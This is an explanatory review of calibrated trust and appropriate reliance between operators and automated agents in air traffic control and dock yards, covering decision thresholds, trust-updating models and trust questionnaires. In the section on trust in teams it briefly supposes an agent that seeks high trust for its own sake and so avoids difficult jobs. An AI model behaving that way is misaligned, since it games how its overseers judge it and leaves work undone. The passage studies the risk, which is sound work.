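# Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in human-robot teams: air traffic control and dock yard logistics

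## What calibrated trust means, and how people and machines share the work

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that matches what the machine can do. Appropriate reliance is the behaviour that should go with it, which means relying on the machine when that is the better choice and not otherwise. Both terms come from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Many times in a shift, a person has to decide whether to act on a machine's output, check it first, or overrule it. This happens when a warning appears on an air traffic controller's screen, or when an automated crane in a container terminal stops halfway through a lift and its camera picture goes to an operator in an office across the site. People need to check selectively, because they would get little help from the machine if they checked everything and would pass on all of its mistakes if they checked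 nothing.

Researchers call the machine in these teams an agent, meaning a software system or robot that gives advice or acts with some independence. Agents range from simple alerts to driverless tractors and digital controllers that direct aircraft.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, a review whose definition of trust researchers still quote, Lee and See (2004) treat trust as an attitude. A person who trusts an agent expects it to help achieve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent's output or action stand, or acting on it. Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

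People often don't rely on automation even when they trust it. A controller may think highly of a tool that suggests headings and still never open it during a busy half hour. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and mean to use it but lack the time to engage it. Rules can have the same effect. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. They report that controllers there are trained never to rely solely on tools for a decision, so a controller who fully expects the display to be right will check something else as well. Liability can also limit reliance. If a terminal holds its remote crane operators answerable for damaged cargo, an operator who has watched the crane set down thousands of containers cleanly may still take over for the last metre when the container holds something expensive.

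In all three cases trust is high and reliance is low. Reliance can also be high when trust is low, as when a tired operator with six machines waiting lets through a proposal that looks slightly off. In experiments from the 1990s, operators' reliance depended on their confidence in their own abilities as well as on their trust in the automation. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) cite these experiments in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation.

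Some researchers instead define trust as a kind of willingness. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) uses an older definition from organisational research, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Kelly and colleagues define it as the extent to which a user is willing to act on a tool's recommendations. Lee and See object that if trust is already an intention or an action, its effect gets mixed up with the effects of workload and self-confidence. Their objection seems right for workplaces with many rules and little spare time. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops across several disciplines, finds that most accounts now separate trust from reliance.

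A more basic doubt is whether controllers think about trust at all. Kelly and colleagues found that the word never appears in the UK reports on short-term conflict alert, a tool that warns controllers of aircraft on converging paths. The reports cover whether the alert is acceptable in operation and how often it distracts. Kelly and colleagues add that there is some evidence that controllers mostly ask whether a system works. The concept of trust is useful to the extent that attitude and behaviour vary separately, because if they always moved together, one could study behaviour alone.

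An agent's trustworthiness is how well it actually does the job under given conditions. Tielman and colleagues describe a broader notion, common in research on trust between people, that includes integrity and benevolence as well as ability. For a crane or a conflict alert, ability matters most. But in Lee and See's account, people base their trust on information about the automation's record (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose), and purpose is something like benevolence. A routing tool designed to save fuel might be excellent at that and still be a poor guide to keeping aircraft apart.

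### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust that exceeds an agent's trustworthiness is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is undertrust. Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", but Tielman and colleagues reserve that word for a belief that the other party may act against one's interests. De Visser and colleagues describe calibration as a process of reducing prediction error, in which a person expects a certain level of performance, sees what happens and adjusts. They add that people can also misjudge their own performance, so an operator who judges the machine accurately may still wrongly overrule it because they overrate their own skill.

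Matching trust to capability on average is a weak standard, and Lee and See add two further dimensions. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. For example, a yard might have three automated cranes that finish 99, 90 and 60 percent of their lifts without help, and a supervisor who trusts all three about as much as the middle one deserves. The supervisor's trust is not far off for the group, but it has what Lee and See call poor resolution, because a large difference in capability produces almost no difference in trust.

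Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the agent or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a controller might trust a prediction tool for aircraft in level flight but doubt it for climbing ones, if the tool performs worse for those. Experimental evidence suggests that people manage this only partly. In a 1996 study summarised by Kelly and colleagues, people running a simulated industrial plant who distrusted a pump's faulty display also came to distrust that pump's control system, which worked well. Their distrust did not spread to similar but independent systems. High temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A supervisor of driverless vehicles would trust them less when heavy rain degrades their sensors and more again once the rain clears.

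Case-by-case judgement matters because the decisions arrive one at a time. Discrimination is the ability to tell an agent's sound outputs from its unsound ones. Acceptance rate is a much cruder measure, the share of proposals that a person accepts, sound or not. If an agent makes 100 proposals and 90 are sound, one controller might accept the 90 sound proposals and reject the rest. Another might accept 80 of the 90 sound proposals and all 10 unsound ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90 percent, equal to the agent's reliability, so both look perfectly calibrated in the totals even though the second controller accepted every error the agent made.

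### Misuse, disuse and silence

The usual terms for what goes wrong between people and automation come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. Parasuraman and Riley say it commonly results from false alarms, because designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous event is, so most alarms are false. Abuse means that designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance. This leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain and encourages misuse and disuse.

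Lee and See give examples from outside aviation and ports. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

Misuse is harder to establish than these cases suggest. Monitoring a reliable machine too little is commonly called complacency. Kelly and colleagues report that in 1999 the psychologist Neville Moray re-analyzed the experiment researchers most often cited as proof of it. He concluded that the participants had probably behaved optimally, even though they missed some faults. It is rational to check a machine less often when it seldom fails, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some faults. A missed fault therefore isn't enough to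 show misuse, because one also needs to know how often the person checked and how often they should have.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance with a warning system from reliance on it. Compliance means doing what a warning calls for when it sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrower sense, means going without precautions as long as the system stays quiet. For example, a controller complies by turning an aircraft when an alert appears, and relies on the system by scanning one corner of the sector less often because they expect an alert if anything is wrong there.

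The agent's false alarms are a reason to comply less readily with its alerts, and its misses are a reason to trust its silence less. Trust in silence is also much harder to study than compliance with alerts. An operations log can show that an alert sounded and that the controller issued an instruction eight seconds later, but it does not record when a controller looked elsewhere because no alert had sounded.

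### The control room

Air traffic control divides the sky into pieces small enough for a person to manage. According to Procter and Rouncefield, each region has an air navigation service provider, and the region's airspace consists of sectors with set boundaries on the map and in altitude. A controller must train and qualify on a sector before taking charge of it, and in the UK must then control for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. The controller directs the aircraft in the sector, while a planner working alongside coordinates aircraft moving to and from neighbouring sectors. Both belong to a watch, a group that regularly works the same shifts.

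For a long time the controller's basic equipment was radar, radio and flight progress strips, which are paper or electronic slips that carry the details of each flight. Controllers later got decision tools as well. Procter and Rouncefield describe one that uses the clearances controllers have issued (permissions to fly a certain route and level) to detect conflicts, which are predicted losses of the required spacing. In upper airspace, that spacing is typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

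A conflict alert is an automated warning to the controller that two aircraft will come too close if nothing changes. The best-known example is short-term conflict alert, which UK controllers have used operationally since March 1996. It looks ahead a couple of minutes at most and serves as a safety net for the controller's own planning. Kelly and colleagues distinguish three problems with it. A false alarm is an alert with no apparent cause, a miss is the absence of an alert that should have come, and a nuisance alert is technically correct but of no practical use because the controller has already acted or otherwise has the situation in hand. Nuisance alerts make it harder to define a sound output, since an alert can be right about the geometry and still distract the controller.

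Controllers came to accept and rely on this tool despite its known reliability problems, according to a survey by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR that Kelly and colleagues discuss. Their explanation is that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limits and can see its benefits to them. That fits the idea of calibration well, but a survey of attitudes cannot show that controllers relied on the alert in the right cases.

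A conflict resolution tool goes beyond an alert by displaying a heading, level or speed change that would keep the aircraft apart. The controller decides whether to issue it. Kelly and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale of automation that can be used to classify such tools. At step 4 the computer suggests one option, at step 5 it carries out the option if the person approves, and at step 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the option within a limited time. Procter and Rouncefield expect that either the controller will run the sector and accept or reject a future agent's recommendations, or the agent will run the sector and the controller will step in when a proposed action looks wrong.

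When the agent only recommends, a distracted controller who does nothing has rejected the advice, at least for the moment, but when the agent acts unless someone stops it, the same inattention counts as reliance.

Pilots have their own agent, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). This onboard equipment exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and works independently of the controller. If it calculates a danger of collision, it issues a TCAS advisory, which instructs the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Pilots are generally required to follow the advisory even when it contradicts the controller. This requirement makes pilots rely more on automation, whatever they think of the equipment, while UK controllers' training makes them rely on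 it less.

### The dock yard

A dock yard is the area of a port or freight site where containers and trailers move between the quay, the stacks, the loading docks and the gates. In a container terminal, a quay crane on rails lifts a container off the ship. A tractor or a straddle carrier (a tall vehicle on legs that picks up a container and drives with it) takes it inland, where a stacking crane puts it in a stack to wait for a lorry or train. Yards that serve warehouses have no quay and handle mostly trailers, which tractors move between parking places and loading doors.

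Ports are only partly automated, according to the trade outlet Robotics and Automation News. Cranes were automated first because they move along fixed rails or within defined stacks, and in many terminals each operator now oversees several from a control room. Automated straddle carriers navigate a mapped area using satellite positioning and laser sensors. Driverless tractors and similar vehicles, whose loads can exceed 40 tonnes, stay within electronically fenced zones under strict speed limits and continuous supervision. Planning software called a terminal operating system assigns jobs and orders thousands of moves a day across ships, stacks and gates. The outlet also says automated carriers reduce the risk of accidents, but it gives no figures, so the claim is of little use for judging how much trust the machines deserve.

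People in such a yard interact with its agents in different ways. Supervisors watch the flow of work and can override the planning software's sequence. Remote operators handle exceptions, the cases that the automation cannot finish, such as a container that sits crooked on its stack. An operator who sees a crane only when it has failed has little basis for estimating how often it succeeds, and might understandably undertrust it.

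Mechanics, lorry drivers and workers who fasten containers or plug in refrigerated ones also work on the ground. Terminals try to keep them apart from moving machines with fences and procedures that halt traffic in a zone before anyone enters. A mechanic who enters a halted zone relies on the agent as heavily as anyone on the site, but may have no display to check and no control for overruling it.

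### Team or tool

In a human-robot team, at least one person and one agent depend on each other to do a shared job. De Visser and colleagues explicitly count software without a body as an agent. Tielman and colleagues require a shared goal, a distinct role for each member and some interdependence. Interdependence is the main thing that separates a team from a user with a tool. A calculator is a tool because a controller who ignores it loses only time. A controller and an agent depend on each other if the controller has handed part of the monitoring to the agent and the agent cannot predict anything without the controller's clearances.

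"Team" can suggest more equality than these workplaces have. *Engineering Human–Machine Teams for Trusted Collaboration* (2020) separates collaboration, where partners do the work together with similar knowledge and standing, from cooperation, where they split the work and may stand in a hierarchy. By these definitions, most work in control rooms and yards is cooperation. Remote crane operators take over tasks from machines all day, and the same paper describes handing over control as a hard problem in both directions. When a machine passes a task back, there needs to be some assurance that the person is attentive and able to take it.

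A conflict alert is barely a teammate, because it conveys a single message and a person cannot discuss it with the system. Simple alerts still belong in any account of calibrated trust, mainly because most of the long-run evidence from real operations concerns them, while digital controllers remain largely in research. Alerts also present people with the basic choice between acting, checking and overruling. But they don't offer a plan for the person to evaluate, so applying findings about alerts to resolution advice requires an argument for why those findings should carry over.

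Control rooms and yards are both cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical things, so a software error can send an aircraft, crane or vehicle the wrong way. Yard software often controls equipment directly, but in air traffic control a controller usually still gives the instruction by voice and a pilot carries it out, so two people can catch the error if they have time.

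The biggest difference in a physical setting may be how much time people have to decide. Kelly and colleagues discuss the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki's argument that some events move too fast for an operator to revise their trust and decide, so the automation must have the authority to act. If that is right, people must decide beforehand whether to let the agent operate under those conditions at all. A driverless tractor can usually brake and wait for a human, which makes checking fairly easy, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a collision cannot be undone. This difference affects what people working in each setting can learn from the other.

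Few decisions in either place affect only one machine, so even stopping can cause problems. A halted tractor can hold up the vehicles behind it and leave a quay crane with nowhere to put its next container. A controller who accepts a bad level change for one flight may create a conflict with a third aircraft or pass a problem to the next sector's planner.

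## When an operator should rely on an agent: the theory

Nearly every response to a machine has some downside, such as a turn that puts an aircraft behind schedule or a halted tractor that leaves a quay crane waiting. To decide whether to act on a warning, an operator has to weigh that downside against the loss a response might avoid.

### Acting, ignoring or checking

Let p be the chance that the warning is true, L the loss that a response would avoid if it is true, and c the cost of responding, which buys nothing if the warning is false. An operator who responds pays c either way. An operator who ignores the warning pays L if it was true and nothing otherwise, which averages out at p × L. Responding is the cheaper choice when

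p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L.

The reliance threshold is the ratio c / L. If c, the loss from a needless response, is a hundredth of L, the loss that a warranted response avoids, the operator should respond to any warning with more than a 1 percent chance of being true. L is zero for a nuisance alert, even an accurate one, because the operator has already responded and a second response would avoid no further loss.

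A controller who rejects conflict resolution advice usually follows their own plan instead. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a choice between the agent's recommendation and the person's. The rational choice is the one with the higher expected payoff given the information available. The paper defines reliance only for cases where the two recommendations differ, because when they match, one can't tell whose recommendation the person followed.

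Operators can often check a warning quickly before deciding whether to respond. Suppose a check always reveals the truth but adds a loss of k. The operator then loses k every time and c only when the warning is true, for an average of k + p × c. Checking is better than responding straight away if k is less than (1 − p) × c, and better than ignoring the warning if k is less than p × (L − c). These two limits are equal when p = c / L, so a check is worth most when responding and ignoring would otherwise be equally good. It is worth little when the warning is almost certainly true, or so unlikely to be true that the expected loss from ignoring it, p × L, is small.

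A test is useful only if some result would change what one does next, and even then it may not be worth its cost. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately? (2026)* puts language models through 74 scenarios in which they may pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of them. In 17, neither available test would have lowered later costs even if it had been free. In one scenario, a test costing 0.30 reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. The models' behaviour is little evidence of how controllers or crane operators behave, but the same comparison between a test's cost and the loss it is expected to prevent applies to them.

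Checking an agent's answers also teaches the operator about the agent, a benefit that the formula for a single decision leaves out. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System (2026)*, simulated users can do a task alone, accept the agent's answer or verify it. Only verifying gives them accurate information about the agent, while unverified use gives them a noisier and more favorable impression. However, a controller who turns an aircraft as soon as a conflict alert sounds may never find out whether the alert was true, because the turn removes the evidence.

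### A warning that is usually false

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1 in 1,000 encounters between aircraft is a real conflict, and an alert sounds in 95 percent of real conflicts and 2 percent of harmless encounters. In 100,000 encounters, the alert sounds for 95 of the 100 real conflicts and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless encounters. About 4.5 percent of these 2,093 alerts are true.

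A controller who believes that the great majority of these alerts are false is calibrated. If L is 1,000 times c, the reliance threshold is 0.1 percent, far below an alert's 4.5 percent chance of being true. Ignoring an alert leads to an average loss of about 45c, compared with c for responding. Over all 100,000 encounters, responding to every alert leads to a total loss of about 7,100c, including 5,000c for the five conflicts that triggered no alert, while ignoring every alert leads to a loss of 100,000c. A controller who ignores the alerts therefore makes the wrong decision despite holding a correct belief, probably by asking whether an alert is more likely true than false instead of whether p exceeds c / L.

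In the same example, the absence of an alert is good evidence that an encounter is safe. Only 5 of the 97,907 encounters without an alert are real conflicts, about 1 in 20,000. Treating each one as a conflict would do roughly 20 times as much harm as it prevented.

If the controller first makes a perfect check that costs a fifth as much as a response, the average cost per alert falls from c to about 0.25c. But if the check wrongly dismisses 5 percent of the true alerts, the average rises to about 2.5c, and the controller would do better to respond without checking. A check with this cost has to catch more than 98 percent of the real conflicts to be worthwhile. When L is large, a quick check that seems prudent can therefore be worse than following every alert, even before counting the time it takes.

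An operator should respond differently to the same alert when the stakes are smaller. A yard sensor might have the same error rates and base rate but warn of a trailer parked slightly out of line, where a scrape costs only ten times as much as a needless stop. The threshold is then 10 percent, so stopping for every warning would be wasteful. Checking a camera picture first is the best choice if it costs less than about 0.4c and shows for certain whether the warning is correct.

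### What each error costs

An operator who overtrusts an agent misses some of its failures, partly because they look less often. The University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* (2019) describes the result as excessive neglect time, meaning the machine runs too long without anyone intervening. Skill probably suffers too, since someone who rarely sets down a container by hand may be slower to take over when the crane fails. Managers could easily overlook the loss of skill because daily figures look fine until a takeover goes badly.

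Undertrust wastes time and capacity. A remote operator who watches every lift of one crane is not watching the others, so a terminal that bought automation to let one person oversee six machines may find that one person oversees only three. Operators who ignore a warning system or switch it off because of its false alarms also miss its true warnings. Overtrust can cause serious harm. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) cites a case in which operators acted on the Patriot missile system's targeting and shot down a Royal Air Force jet.

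*Counting the Bandages (2026)*, a mathematical model of workers checking AI output, suggests that overtrust causes larger losses than undertrust. In the model, the longer a worker checks, the less likely an error is to escape, and a well-informed worker stops when more checking would cost more than it saves. If the agent's true error rate is m times what the worker believes, the worker's avoidable loss is m − 1 − ln m, in units set by the cost of checking. A worker who thinks the agent errs a tenth as often as it does (m = 10) loses 6.7 units, compared with 1.4 for a worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does (m = 0.1).

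The model also predicts that, as long as some checking is still worthwhile, a better agent won't reduce the errors that escape well-calibrated workers, because they will check less. Making the output easier to verify would reduce both the escaped errors and the time spent checking. Both predictions depend on how the chance of finding an error grows with checking time. For a controller, time spent checking also matters more in heavy traffic, because a minute spent on one alert is a minute away from every other aircraft. The case for erring towards suspicion therefore seems weaker in a busy sector than at a desk.

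Designers face a related problem when they set an alert's threshold, the level of predicted danger at which it sounds. The danger scores of real conflicts and harmless encounters overlap on any scale, so lowering the threshold catches more conflicts but sets off more false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. The table continues the constructed example, with L again at 1,000c, and assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

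| Setting, per 100,000 encounters | Conflicts caught | Conflicts missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Cost of acting on every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 1 | about 8,500 | 1.2% | about 9,600c |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | about 2,000 | 4.5% | about 7,100c |
| Strict | 87 | 13 | about 500 | 15% | about 13,600c |

The middle setting has the lowest total loss of the three here, but if L were only 100c, the strict setting would have the lowest, at about 1,900c. The best setting therefore depends on the stakes and on how controllers respond to alerts, as well as on the sensor. If controllers respond to only half of the alerts at the sensitive setting, about 50 conflicts go unanswered instead of 1, which is far worse than the strict setting with full compliance. Reducing misses and false alarms together requires a detector that better separates the two kinds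 of encounter.

### How trust changes with experience

Operators rarely have an official figure for p, so they mostly estimate it from experience. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) models this estimate with a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. The distribution is defined by two running totals, α and β. Each success of the agent adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a possibly different weight to β. Expected trust is α / (α + β).

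Suppose an operator has seen 9 successes and 1 failure, each with a weight of 1. Trust is 9 / 10, or 0.90. If the agent fails again and the operator gives this failure a weight of 3, the totals become 9 and 4, and trust falls to 9 / 13, or 0.69. It then takes 27 successes in a row to bring trust back to 36 / 40, or 0.90. If the new failure had a weight of 1, trust would have fallen to 0.82, and 9 successes would have restored it. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time has only about a 6 percent chance of 27 straight successes.

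An operator who always weights failures more heavily than successes won't become calibrated, even with long experience. In Guo and Yang's model, trust in an agent with reliability r settles at r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f), where s and f are the weights on successes and failures. With r at 0.90 and failures weighted 3 to 1, trust settles at 0.75. Whether this permanent undertrust does harm depends on the reliance threshold. An operator who should rely on the agent whenever p is above 0.5 will still decide correctly with trust at 0.75, but one with a threshold of 0.8 will keep rejecting the agent even though its reliability is above the threshold.

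Guo and Yang fitted their model to the trust ratings of 39 people who worked with simulated surveillance drones, and failures generally carried more weight than successes. The model's predictions were off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It fitted badly for a few people who reported almost no trust throughout, and for others whose trust swung up and down in a way that constant weights could not reproduce. The model also assumes that the agent's ability is constant and that each result is known immediately, which is doubtful for a conflict alert.

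In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an imperfect aid. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points out of 100 on average, and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. In earlier experiments, including one by Lee and Moray in 1992 with a simulated pasteurization plant, trust also fell sharply after rare faults.

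Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even when the two have equal weight. In the Beta model with equal weights, one failure lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.82, while one success raises it only to 0.91. Once trust has settled, rises and falls must cancel out, so with an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, the average fall must be four times the average rise, whatever the weights. Yang and colleagues measured falls only about three times as large as the rises. Their final trust ratings are better evidence that failures weigh more. After 40 trials, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 for aids with reliabilities of 70, 80 and 90 percent. If we treat these ratings as probabilities and assume they had settled, they correspond to failures counting between 1.4 and 2 times as much as successes. This estimate is rough because a trust rating isn't really a probability.

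The evidence is mixed. De Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, cite an early study in which trust in unmanned vehicles grew with experience even though the robot made many mistakes. Trust could have grown because it started low, which would be consistent with failures affecting trust more than successes do.

Trust depends on the consequences of an aid's advice as well as on how often the advice is right. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led people to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when they kept that answer. It rose by 1.9 points when right advice corrected them and by 1.2 when it agreed with them. If operators behave similarly, controllers will learn too little about the tool from errors they catch in time, even though those errors are just as informative about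 its reliability as errors that do damage.

All these models update their estimate of trust after a task is finished. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales (2024)* presents a model that updates the estimate at every step of a robot's movement instead. This approach might suit a crane lift, where an operator can see a container begin to swing well before the lift fails.

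### Trust in teams

A yard supervisor who has a bad experience with one machine may trust the others less. De Visser, Momen and colleagues call this the system-wide trust effect, and describe an experiment in which one faulty drone lowered trust in three that worked perfectly. This loss of trust can be reasonable. If six cranes run the same software and one misreads a container's corner, the other five may well make the same error, so the operator should trust them somewhat less too. A worn cable on one crane is much weaker evidence about the others. To judge how far a failure should lower their trust in other machines, operators need to know its cause, and they may have no way to find out during a shift.

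People also learn about machines from each other. The trust inference and propagation model in *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) adds this to the Beta model. When a colleague reports more trust in a robot than the listener has, the listener's α increases, and when the colleague reports less, β increases. The increase is the gap between the two trust values, multiplied by the listener's trust in the colleague and by a coefficient for how strongly the listener responds to such reports.

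In a constructed example, a crane operator has totals of α = 9 and β = 1, so the operator's trust in the crane is 0.90. A colleague reports trust of 0.50 in the same crane. If the operator trusts the colleague at 0.8 and the coefficient is 5, β grows by 5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the operator's trust in the crane falls to 0.78. If the operator trusts the colleague at only 0.2, trust in the crane falls only to 0.87.

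Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model on 15 pairs of people, each working with two drones that were right 90 and 60 percent of the time. The model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a version that used only direct experience. Part of this improvement is expected because they fitted both versions to the same ratings they were trying to explain, and the full model had two extra parameters for each person and drone.

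The model assumes that colleagues report their trust truthfully, and it doesn't track where their trust came from. On a watch, three controllers who saw the same false alert could each tell a fourth about it, and the fourth would count one event three times. Sharing experience helps calibrate trust most when colleagues say what happened and under what conditions, so that others can recognise reports of the same event.

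In a mutual relationship, the agent also forms an estimate of the person, which may include how much the person trusts it. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect (2021)* describes a robot that predicts its teammate's trust from its own successes and failures and uses that prediction when choosing what to do. Such predictions could help an agent decide when to offer more evidence for a proposal. But an agent that pursues high trust for its own sake might avoid difficult jobs instead of getting better at them.

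An agent can also estimate how far it should rely on the person. In her dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) calls this estimate artificial trust and argues that it should cover the person's willingness to do a task as well as their competence. In one of her studies, people wanted artificial teammates to respect their preferences in routine work, but put efficiency first when the task was urgent or the stakes were high. These estimates may be more useful in large teams. *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation (2024)* compared several trust models for assigning tasks, and the models generally gave better results with ten people and ten robots than in smaller teams.

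Centeio Jorge warns that machines which trust or distrust people can harm them and undermine their autonomy. In a yard, planning software might rate remote operators by how quickly they free stuck cranes. An operator who got the hardest cases would look slow. The software would then send the next cases to someone else, so it would never collect the evidence that could correct its low rating.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right target

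*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI (2023)*, a survey of how researchers evaluate trust in AI, states the usual view that preventing both disuse and overtrust would ensure appropriate reliance. Critics can object that calibrated trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate reliance.

Calibrated trust isn't sufficient for appropriate reliance. A controller can know that 4.5 percent of alerts are true and still rely on them too little by ignoring them all. Even with the right threshold for acting, knowing the agent's average accuracy may not help with the case at hand. Cancro and colleagues point out that someone who knows an agent is right 99 percent of the time still can't tell whether the present case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong.

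Guo, Wu and colleagues measure this by comparing what a person achieved with what a perfectly rational decision-maker could have achieved with the same information. They split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the agent too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The controller whose acceptance rate matched the agent's reliability, but who accepted all 10 of its unsound proposals, has only discrimination loss if the controller would have chosen differently from the agent every time, the display held enough information to tell sound proposals from unsound ones, and every error is equally serious. Training that raised or lowered this controller's general trust would not address the problem.

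Calibrated trust isn't necessary for appropriate reliance either, because an operator's belief only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. When the threshold is 0.1 percent, a controller who thinks 60 percent of alerts are true and one who thinks 1 percent are true will both correctly respond. A rule can also produce appropriate reliance, as the one on TCAS advisories does for pilots whenever the advisory is sound.

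Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, go further and question whether calibration makes sense for every kind of decision. They regard relying on an agent as one of several ways to cope with uncertainty, along with following a rule, taking small steps or waiting. Calibration presupposes that someone can tell whether the agent's output was correct, that the standard for correctness doesn't change, and that people have already settled the goals and options. Benk and Sokol accept it for well-defined problems. When people are still working out what they want, they argue, calibration reduces the decision to whether to trust the machine and hides the harder work of framing the problem, though they don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

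Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction (2023)* calls trust appropriate when the person's belief about the agent is accurate, and calibrated when the person reached that accurate belief by correcting earlier errors. Under these definitions, a newcomer can have appropriate trust by luck. *From Process to Evidence (2026)*, which is about lawyers who use AI, defines calibration as the match between belief and capability, and does not include the attitude of trust. It measures appropriate reliance separately, by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

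This separation gives a good reply to the claim that calibration is unnecessary. The rule for acting on a warning requires a value of p, and a person with the wrong value may decide well only until conditions change. The controller who thinks 60 percent of alerts are true does fine at a threshold of 0.1 percent. In a task where a needless response is a tenth as bad as the loss it guards against, the same belief would lead them to respond to every warning, although at the true rate of 4.5 percent they should ignore it or check first. Accurate beliefs let people adjust to new stakes, unlike a lucky error or a fixed rule. Calibration is therefore worth aiming for as part of good decision-making, provided that one also measures whether people can tell cases apart and use a sensible threshold.

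The reply works best where the problem is well defined. Whether two aircraft will pass within five nautical miles of each other has an answer, even if a controller turns one of them first and nobody can observe it. Resolution advice is harder to judge, because a heading that keeps two aircraft apart can still use too much fuel or add work for the next sector. A software plan that orders thousands of container moves is harder still to judge, because nobody can rerun the day with a different sequence. Benk and Sokol's criticism is strong here, and a supervisor may need to discuss what the plan should achieve before asking how far to trust it.

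## How trust and reliance are measured

Checking whether trust is calibrated requires measuring both how much a person trusts an agent and how well the agent does its job. Most trust questionnaires measure only trust. A controller who scores 6 out of 7 may be well calibrated or badly overtrusting, depending on how well the agent performs. Judging reliance also requires knowing what the person did with each output and whether that output was sound.

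### Questionnaires

The Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has twelve statements that people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five are negative, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable". Kelly and colleagues reprint all twelve. To develop the scale, Jian's team collected words that people connect with trust and distrust, asked how closely each word related to either, and had participants compare the words in pairs. Researchers usually score the scale by reversing the negative items, so that a 2 for "wary" becomes a 6, and averaging all twelve.

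Reverse-scoring the distrust items assumes that distrust is just low trust. Jian's data supported this assumption, but a crane operator can think a crane is unreliable without being suspicious of it. Kelly and colleagues find the wording emotive and warn that terms such as "deceptive" could make people suspicious who weren't before. The item "I am familiar with the system" is also odd, because it raises the trust score even of an operator who is mainly familiar with the system's failures.

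Körber's Trust in Automation scale (2019) has 19 items, listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). They cover the system's competence, its predictability, the person's familiarity with similar systems, the developers' intentions, the person's general readiness to trust automation, and trust itself. People rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and researchers average each group of items separately, which helps them diagnose problems. If crane operators disagree with "The system state was always clear to me", they probably need a better display, whereas low ratings for reliability suggest that the crane is unreliable or that the operators underrate it. A single average would hide this difference and mix in items that aren't about the crane, such as "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems".

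EUROCONTROL commissioned a questionnaire for controllers, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI). Kelly and colleagues describe its development in a companion volume to their review. Controllers marked their overall trust from 0 to 100 percent at the start and end of a period, rated the tool on seven dimensions such as accuracy and robustness, and showed how their trust was divided among equipment, colleagues, pilots and themselves. Four controllers tried an early version in November 2000, and twenty tried a later one that December, both during simulations in France. The twenty reported low trust after a week of technical faults, so the index responded to poor reliability, but it's unclear how much of that low trust was in the simulator rather than the tool.

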